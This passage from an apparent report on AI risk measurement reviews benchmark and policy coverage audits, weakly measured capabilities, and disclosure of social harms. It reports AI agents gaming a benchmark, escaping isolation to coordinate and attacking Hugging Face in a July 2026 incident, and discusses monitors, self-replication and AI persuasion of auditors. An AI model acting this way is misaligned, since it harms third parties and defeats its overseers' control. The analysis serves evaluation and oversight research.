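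Bench-2-CoP reasonably defends its selection of benchmarks as the ones that major developers most often cite in their model cards and technical reports. It does not claim that no others exist, and it acknowledges that companies also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from organisations such as METR. It claims only that the public evidence companies commonly offer falls well short of what the Code requires them to assess.

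That claim is easier to defend, but the paper does not always keep to it. Elsewhere it says that the field lacks "any standardized method" for detecting these capabilities, which a study of six benchmarks cannot establish. Even the narrower claim has a weakness, because many companies report the same general benchmarks but their tests for dangerous capabilities vary. Selecting the benchmarks that developers cite most often will therefore tend to miss dedicated tests, including any that a company describes in the same document as its MMLU score. The public evidence has also changed since August 2025. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI publicly designated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

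A regulator can still use the finding that good results on these six benchmarks provide almost no evidence about cyber offence, CBRN weapons or loss of control, no matter how many thousands of questions a company cites.

The number of questions is also a poor guide to how well a risk is tested. Adding RepliBench to the corpus would raise the count for self-replication from zero to 86, or 0.04% of the new total. The paper classes anything below 1,000 questions as "minimal" coverage, so self-replication would still count as minimally covered. Yet a regulator would learn far more about self-replication from those 86 tasks than from another hundred thousand exam questions.

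### Nominal and valid coverage

*Nominal coverage* is the share of listed risks to which a coder has assigned at least one item. *Valid coverage* counts a risk only if at least one of its items is actually relevant to it. The gap between the two is widest in the last part of Bench-2-CoP, which combines the paper's 22 labels into the Code's four risks. The Code does not say which labels belong to which risk, so the paper bases its own mapping on how particular capabilities and propensities might lead to each kind of harm.

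| Risk in the Code | Labels credited | Reported coverage | Largest contributor | Most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulation, persuasion and deception: 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
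| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

These figures make manipulation look more thoroughly tested than it is. Hallucination and bias make up 94% of its total, and most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, where the coder treated a wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not tried to influence anyone. The team itself says that MMLU conflates a lack of knowledge with the more dangerous tendency to make things up, yet it counts those questions towards manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the corpus, are labelled as testing manipulation, persuasion or deception.

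The team calculated the 88.2% by dividing the number of manipulation labels by the number of questions, so a question with two of these labels counts twice. Double labelling was common. The 6,511 questions in BIG-Bench Hard, for example, received 7,126 propensity labels. If any question has more than one manipulation label, the share of questions with at least one is below 88.2%, but the published tables don't show by how much.

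Cyber offence has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Of its 1,595 labels, 1,353 (85%) are for lawlessness, and about three-quarters of those come from MMLU. The team says that the questions labelled "misalignment" mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The lawlessness questions probably test knowledge of the law in much the same way. Knowing the law is weak evidence that a model would obey it, and no evidence that it can break into a network. The lawlessness labels also count towards CBRN. Without them, cyber offence has 242 labels, most of them for using tools.

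Some of the individual labels look doubtful. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability. These near-identical totals suggest that Gemini gave most of the questions the same labels, although the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this. The team's worked example from this benchmark is a puzzle about pushing boulders around a grid. It's hard to see how three-quarters of such an exam could reveal harmful tendencies, yet the team praises the benchmark as the only one that meaningfully tests for them.

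The team argues that generous labelling makes its estimates of the gaps conservative, because stricter coding would leave even fewer relevant questions. This is correct for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but for manipulation the labelling hid the gap. A funder who relied on the 88.2% figure might conclude that manipulation needs no new tests, although this corpus contains hardly any.

Li and colleagues' audit starts from a better corpus for dangerous behaviour, but its result also depends on what counts as coverage. They distinguish between a benchmark's primary targets and risks that it touches on incidentally. All ten of their categories are covered if both count, but coverage falls to 90% if only primary targets do, because seven benchmarks touch on robustness and none has it as a main purpose.

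A stricter standard would accept only benchmarks that run agents in containers (isolated environments with real tools) or on live systems. The team coded just five of the 40 benchmarks as doing so, and those five have primary coverage of four categories: hidden instructions that hijack an agent, tool misuse, misaligned goals and privacy. Coverage would then be 40%, and the categories lost would include autonomy and multi-agent risks. This standard may be too strict, because a simplified test can still give useful warning. But Li and colleagues found that more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones testing similar risks.

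None of the nine multi-agent benchmarks tests how one agent's error might cascade through a system of connected agents, and all nine limit the agents to a fixed set of tools. A reader who saw only the number of benchmarks would think the multi-agent category was the best covered of the ten.

The coding behind these figures had a weaker check than Bench-2-CoP's. One author assigned all the labels, then three language models reviewed the table and suggested no change to 99.1% of its 450 cells. Li and colleagues warn that this is not the same as two people coding independently, and that it probably overstates reliability because the models could see the existing labels. A few errors would matter little for categories with several benchmarks, but a single missed benchmark would make the zero for robustness wrong.

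Careful coding also can't establish whether a benchmark measures what it is named for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes how validity erodes through chains of proxies. A developer might use a refusal rate as a proxy for a model's safety, and the model's safety as a proxy for harm in the world, losing some validity at each step. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. An auditor who codes a benchmark by its stated purpose will miss this loss of validity.

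### Laws and policies as the corpus

The MIT AI Risk Initiative applied the same method to governance documents, using a language model to code about 1,000 laws, proposals and other texts against a list of 24 risks. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by a research centre at Georgetown University, and most originate in the United States. They most often cover security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare (the possible interests of AI systems themselves), multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

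*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 US federal documents from this collection, dated between January 2020 and January 2026. For each risk, a document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it explicitly describes governance measures or mitigations, usually in a paragraph or more. The scores separate breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those documents that score 3.

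| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Of these, with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40.1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16.3% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |
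| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

A risk can have high breadth but low depth, or the reverse. Almost half the documents mention security vulnerabilities, but fewer than a quarter of those describe what to do about them. Toxic content comes up in only 38 documents, yet it has the greatest depth of any risk. No risk has a depth above 50%. The percentages mean little for the rarest risks, because the 11.1% for multi-agent risks comes from a single document.

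The coding is less reliable than the table suggests. The initiative chose its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing several models with expert reviewers on just six documents. MIT also reports that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a text contains governance-related language. Under the rules, a document that describes an oversight committee should count as covering "governance failure" only if it explains how such a committee might fail. The model is likely to miss that distinction, so the count of 267 documents on governance failure may be too high. The small counts at the bottom of the table are more reliable, because a model that errs towards finding coverage is unlikely to have missed much.

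A risk can be absent from these documents and still have laws that apply to it, because AGORA generally excludes laws that are not specifically about AI, even when they apply to AI. For example, a panel of 272 experts rated the finance sector "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad domain of risk mention finance. Hung and colleagues note that finance already has heavy general regulation, most of which is outside the archive. The 684 documents also include proposals that may never become law, so a risk they cover is not necessarily regulated.

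These counts don't measure the risks themselves, because they record only what officials have written about. When a dashboard operator reports how many laws "cover" a risk, readers learn something about political attention, but not whether the danger is growing.

Comparing the audits shows how loosely attention and measurement are connected.

| Subject | Bench-2-CoP: questions out of 194,955 | Li and colleagues: benchmarks out of 40, primary target only | Hung and colleagues: documents out of 684 |
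|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Discrimination | 56,249 | Not on the list | 87 |
| Privacy | Not on the list | 6 | 184 |
| Power centralisation | Not on the list | Not on the list | 21 |
| AI welfare | Not on the list | Not on the list | 0 |

The number of benchmarks dedicated to multi-agent risks equals the number of federal documents that mention them, and only one of those documents discusses them in any detail. Researchers seem to have taken up the subject before officials did. The reverse is true of power centralisation, which a few officials have written about but neither audit of benchmarks checked for.

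### Risks that are not on the list

A zero means that an auditor looked for a risk and found nothing, whereas "Not on the list" means that the auditor had no entry for the risk and didn't look for it. The finished audit doesn't show these omissions. Hung and colleagues could report that no federal document discusses AI welfare only because MIT's list has an entry for it. An audit using the Code's 22 labels would not have shown this gap, because none of those labels covers AI welfare.

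Bench-2-CoP instructed the language model to return only labels from the Code's list. A question that tested for a danger outside the list would therefore have come back with no labels, just like a question unrelated to risk. Adding an "other" category, and having a person read the questions placed in it, would catch some of these cases. Coding the same corpus against a second list would catch more. Both remedies help only with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for or write down.

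Few benchmarks test for unforeseen problems. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks by how well people understood the risks they covered. Of these, 170 test for known and predefined problems, such as with a fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers have already anticipated. Five cover failures that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety problems. Only two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen. One used language models to write many new tests, and the other observed several models interacting. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, so an auditor can't rely on their documentation to fill in the list.

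Risks are often added to these lists after something has gone wrong. An AI agent's working memory holds a limited amount of text, and when it fills up, the software around the agent replaces earlier text with a summary. The summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues include this danger under memory risks and report that none of their 40 benchmarks tests for it. They knew to look for it because agents had already lost safety instructions this way and gone on to take destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes.

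## Capabilities that are missing or weakly measured

Some dangers come to light only after they have caused damage. For others there is evidence in advance, but it often fails to reach the dashboards. A reader who finds no real measurement of a capability can't tell which of four things has happened:

- *Never tested.* Nobody has run a suitable test, so researchers would have to design one.
- *Tested but unpublished.* A company or government has results and would have to release them.
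- *Published but absent from dashboards.* The results are in a paper or report, and a dashboard operator would only have to add them.
- *Displayed only through a proxy.* The dashboard has a figure under the right heading, but the figure measures something easier.

Some remedies take much longer than others. An operator might add a published result in an afternoon, while designing a test for something nobody has tested can take years. The table gives the description that best fits each of five capabilities, though some partly fit another as well.

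| Capability | Condition | Who measures it now | What dashboards display instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Tested but largely unpublished | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for itself; METR once, at Anthropic | Length of software and machine-learning tasks |
| Self-replication | Displayed only through a proxy | UK AI Security Institute | Success on simplified steps, or nothing |
| Persuasion | Published but absent from dashboards | UK AI Security Institute staff and university researchers, in occasional studies | Tests of what a model will write, or nothing |
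| Practical help with biology | Displayed only through a proxy | Nobody regularly; one randomised trial used mid-2025 models | Written questions and answers |
| Coordination among large numbers of agents | Never tested at scale, as far as the public record shows | Nobody regularly | Nothing |

### AI research done by AI

An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers might make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. METR's time horizons are the closest measure of this ability on a public dashboard, since some of the tasks are in machine learning. But completing a test task is different from speeding up a laboratory's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI accelerates AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown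 University, also judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research.

Anthropic released an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

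*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned the automation levels. If the two share a misconception about what counts as "leading", the index will reflect it. The sample also omits work that left no written trace.

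In the August data, Claude worked fully autonomously on 0% of the measured work, led 26%, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. A dashboard that displayed only full autonomy would have missed the whole change since February. That would be a serious omission, because AI could speed up research a great deal before anyone fully automates it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

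Anthropic has released other figures that are hard to reconcile with the index. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company said Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September and the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. OpenAI has also published a measure of its own, but neither company's figures can be converted into the other's. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

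An outside estimate by METR that appeared in November put the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff, data on computing power, and unreleased models' test results. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, with considerable uncertainty.

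In informal polls on Slack, by contrast, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR has long doubted that people can answer such surveys accurately, but the two figures could both be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the other half, all of the work would take 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A dashboard operator who used the employees' figure as the pace of AI progress would exaggerate that pace several times over.

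METR's study is a single assessment of one company and relies on that company's own index of benchmark results, so it falls well short of an independent series. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that fuller disclosure would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding methods, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than usual, as METR acknowledges.

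Measurement may improve, since Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

### Self-replication

A model that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. Neither EuroSafeAI's dashboard nor Concordia AI's platform directly measures whether a model can do this. The UK AI Security Institute tests simplified versions of the individual steps, such as obtaining computing power, but cautions that success in these tests does not show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. For instance, a real provider of computing power may demand identification and payment, and its security staff may notice unusual activity.

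Scores on individual steps also don't reliably predict success at the whole task. Suppose replication takes five steps and a model manages each one 80% of the time. It would complete the chain in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of attempts. If it could try each step twice, its success rate would rise to 96% per step and 82% for the chain. But a failed first try might alert someone and end the attempt. An evaluator who has only the five separate scores can't tell which figure is closer to the model's actual success rate.

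Testing the whole chain would be more conclusive, but a test under fully realistic conditions could release the very thing it is meant to detect. Evaluators can run the chain in a sealed environment that imitates real services, though the July incident described below shows that agents do not always stay inside their test environments. For now, component tests are probably the best proxy, and a dashboard could display them as long as it includes the institute's caveat.

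### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much more direct. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team released the study in June and has since added a follow-up from September.

In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers paid cash prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of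 paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | People in the group | Shift they produced, in points, relative to control | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, when each group is compared with the AI results from its own experiment. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and message length.

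The advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of claims. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. An evaluator who asked a model for one short persuasive message would miss most of this effect. Personalisation would also be a doubtful proxy, because the earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had mixed results on how much it helps.

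To test whether people would act as well as change their opinions, the researchers had AI and professional fundraisers ask participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

When the team contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A dashboard that showed only the immediate figure would overstate lasting influence, but showing only the later figure would understate the danger in one-off decisions, because a person can't take back a vote or a payment to a fraudster when the effect wears off. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a stranger.

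Despite those limits, this evidence is among the best available on any dangerous capability, yet none of the model-testing dashboards described earlier displays it. EuroSafeAI's test about role models measures what a model tends to write, not how well it changes people's minds. An operator could fill this gap at moderate cost. The human results already exist, so testing a new model would mostly require new participants and a control group, not another tournament or more world champions.

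### Practical help with biology

Dashboards mostly measure biological risk with written questions. For example, a model might have to explain why an experiment failed and be scored against an answer key or human experts. Such tests are cheap, and operators can repeat them for every new model. A high score means that the model has relevant knowledge, but the danger also depends on whether an untrained person could use that knowledge to do the physical work in the laboratory. That work takes practice, and a novice may not recognise that something has gone wrong and so not think to ask for help.

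Finding out whether a model helps people perform a task requires an *uplift trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups' results. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. They found no significant benefit from the models on the primary outcome.

This result has at least three possible explanations. Written tests may overestimate how much models help beginners. The benefit may be real but too small for the trial to detect. Or the models of mid-2025 may have offered little help while later ones offer more.

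A null result from 153 people can rule out a very large benefit, but it can hardly rule out a doubling of a rare success. If each group had 76 people and a model doubled the true success rate on a hard task from 5% to 10%, the researchers would expect about four successes in the unaided group and eight in the aided group. Fewer than a quarter of such trials would find a difference that met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

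The age of the models matters even more for a dashboard. As of October 2026, no laboratory trial with novices and 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best evidence on practical help is more than a year old, while the models change every few months. These trials are slow because participants have to be recruited, trained in safety and supervised for weeks, and companies have usually replaced the models by the time the results are published.

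The Future of Life Institute's index uses human uplift trials as an indicator of how carefully a company assesses risk, not of how much help its models give. A dashboard could show the latest written test scores beside the date, models and outcome of the last uplift trial. Readers would then see that the trial tested older models than the written tests did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest public account of what they did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, wrote it after working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

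OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible to complete legitimately, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

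Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before this investigation, people outside OpenAI believed only one or two agents were responsible. Accounts of the motive also changed. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

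Almost all the data behind the new count came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that both were outside the investigation's scope, as was the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR adds that its datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that the investigators had so much material that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

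None of the public dashboards described here tracked coordination of this kind. EuroSafeAI and Concordia AI score models individually. The multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued restrict agents to a fixed set of tools, whereas OpenAI's agents set up a channel that nobody had meant them to have. Outsiders also could not have tested the model mainly responsible, which Greenblatt identifies as an internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

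The public had somewhat more evidence about how agents behave during testing and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May and covering February and March, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A careful reader could have learned from it that such behaviour was common. But it was a single report, and no dashboard turned its findings into an indicator that readers could follow from month to month.

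The AI Safety Index came closest. In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely inside the company. The advice was good and timely, but the evidence for that edition ended on 3 June, before the agents began to cooperate, so nothing in it could reflect that change.

Anthropic has since released more useful figures. Mint reports that in August the company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a person.

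These figures add to the public record, but a change in them would be ambiguous. If the share of blocked actions doubled, the agents might be behaving worse or the monitor might have become better at catching bad behaviour. An operator could distinguish the two by regularly planting known examples of bad behaviour and reporting what share the monitor caught. The figures also count single decisions. Anthropic says its monitoring should catch behaviour that builds up across several agents, but the published totals do not show how often it has done so.

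One could object that dashboards and companies were already giving enough warning about cyber capability. By July the warnings were prominent. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a safeguarded successor to Mythos within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

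The objection is right about severity. Anyone who knew how skilled these models were should have expected serious damage if they ever turned that skill on a real target, and had good reason to seal off the tests. The objection is less convincing about likelihood. The high cyber readings were a warning that an attack was possible, but they would have been just as high if every agent had stayed within its assigned task. They therefore could not show whether agents were likely to leave their tasks or help one another do so, or whether agents inside OpenAI were becoming harder to contain. Limits on public access, the usual response to a high cyber reading, also do nothing about an agent that the developer is running itself.

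### Dangers that come from combinations

METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Their technical skill mattered more when combined with persistence and cooperation than on its own. Separate scores for each capability or tendency can miss this kind of danger even if every score is correct.

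Suppose a model leaves its assigned task in 10% of test runs, breaks into another system in 10%, and hides the evidence in 10%. All three behaviours would occur together in one run in 1,000 if they are independent, but in one run in 10 if they always occur in the same runs. A dashboard that reports each behaviour separately would show the same three 10% figures in both cases.

Safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a *fault tree*, a method from the nuclear industry, they start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate marks a point where several failures must all occur. To put a probability on an AND gate, engineers need to know how likely each failure is once the others have happened, which separate scores do not show. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of cyber risk miss these dependencies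 because they treat their factors as independent or nearly so. They suggest Bayesian networks, which represent each probability as conditional on others, but warn that experts find it hard to supply reliable numbers for them.

Large numbers of agents create a related problem. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per run of discovering a way around a restriction. An evaluator who ran a single agent 100 times would see no discovery about 90% of the time and might reasonably report that the model can't do it. Among 1,200 agents, each run once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can talk to each other, they all then know the method. This calculation assumes that the agents search independently. Copies of the same model may well try the same things, which would lower the figure, while sharing partial results would raise it.

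Some existing tests combine capabilities. A long software task requires planning, coding and recovering from mistakes, so METR's time horizons reflect several skills at once. But those skills belong to one agent doing what its evaluators asked. Tests much less often combine capabilities that a dashboard lists under different headings. Hackenburg and colleagues raise one such combination, a misaligned system that uses its persuasive skill on the people who are supposed to audit it. Separate cyber and persuasion scores would not show whether a model would do this. Greenblatt says the agents in the July incident only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so the incident provides little evidence about this combination.

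Evaluators can't test every combination of capabilities. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the number of agents or their tools. Evaluators will have to choose which combinations to test, and fault trees have a weakness here because they work best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance. Records of what agents have already done would help. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Evaluators could then recreate the combination in each logged incident as a test for the next model.

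## Harms that are left out

Tests for combinations of capabilities would catch more dangers, but only those that require an unusually capable model. Models can cause many other harms without being unusually capable. A chatbot that never improved at hacking or biology could still encourage a distressed user to make a ruinous decision, or could turn a stranger's holiday photo into pornography.

Companies tend to base their safety policies on what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original study, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. A threshold suits a danger that appears once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but harm from ordinary use grows with the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous personal advice in one conversation in 100,000 would do so ten times a day with a million daily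 conversations and 10,000 times a day with a billion, even though its capability scores would be the same.

Other harms are hard to see because they fall on people who may not use the AI system themselves. A survey of chatbot users could miss a woman whose photo someone else uploaded, or people who live beside a data centre. Some harms build up so slowly that no single release looks responsible. For others, only the developer has the facts, such as how much electricity it used in training or how much it paid the people who labelled its data.

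### What developers disclose about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) measured how much developers and outsiders report about harms of this kind. It covered 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 came from developers reporting on both their own models and other companies'.

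The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact. A report scored 0 on a dimension if it contained no evaluation, and 1 if it mentioned one only vaguely, for example by stating that the developer checks for the problem. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also score 1 by publishing technical details, such as the type of chip, from which others could estimate them.

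Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them, which is respectable for a scale that requires this much judgement. The scores measure disclosure rather than harm, so a developer that published thorough evidence of severe bias in its model would score 3.

| Dimension | What it includes | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations |
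|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with particular groups | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive images | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from training material | 83% | 162 |
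| Financial cost | Computing and infrastructure | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or screen content | 92% | 0 |

The last column counts each model separately, so one study can supply many evaluations.

The team's main comparison gives developers an average score of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This exaggerates the difference, because the team searched for outside studies topic by topic. A developer who ignored privacy scores 0 on it, while an outsider who ignored privacy is left out of that topic's average. In the release reports alone, 873 of the 1,302 scores are zeros, and the published figures imply an average of about 0.56. Without the zeros, the average is about 1.7 (0.56 × 1,302 / 429). So developers usually report nothing on a given topic, and when they do report something, they give less detail than outsiders.

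Outsiders fill some of these gaps much better than others. Half of their evaluations concern sensitive content, which anyone with access to a model can test by sending it prompts, but they can't learn a company's electricity use or wage rates that way. Reuel and colleagues found 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none of the models' environmental impact. They found no outside evaluations of data and moderation labour for any company. Even developers can lack the facts they need. One interviewee complained that some providers of computing power won't reveal their data centres' zip codes, although location affects the environmental figures.

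The team also reports that disclosure has declined, particularly on bias and environmental impact. The figures below combine its quarterly averages into yearly ones, weighted by the number of reports.

| Year | Release reports | Average score for bias | Average score for environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

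Environmental reporting has fallen sharply. The evidence for a fall in bias reporting is weaker, because the average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. That quarter includes only 11 reports, though, so a few thorough ones could account for the rise. The mix of developers also changes from year to year, and newcomers that disclose little would lower the average even if the others disclosed as much as before. Comparisons within one company avoid that problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

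Interviews with ten people who develop or study evaluations, half of them at for-profit companies, suggest why some harms go unreported. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee thought companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. The team recruited the interviewees through its own contacts, so their views may not be typical. Many developers reported environmental costs in 2022, so a lack of methods can't be the main reason these costs now go unreported. It better explains the gaps in reporting on privacy and moderation labour, where the team says reliable methods are scarce.

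Some developers publish fairness or environmental results only after a model is released. OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also came out well after release. Late reports tend to be more thorough, but many customers have already chosen a model by then.

Reuel and colleagues leave out effects on society at large, including inequality, public trust, jobs and the concentration of authority. They reason that these effects depend on how people use a model after release, while the seven dimensions they chose are largely within a developer's control. "Labour" in their study therefore means the people who label data and screen content, not the people whose jobs AI might replace.

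### Responsible-AI benchmarks

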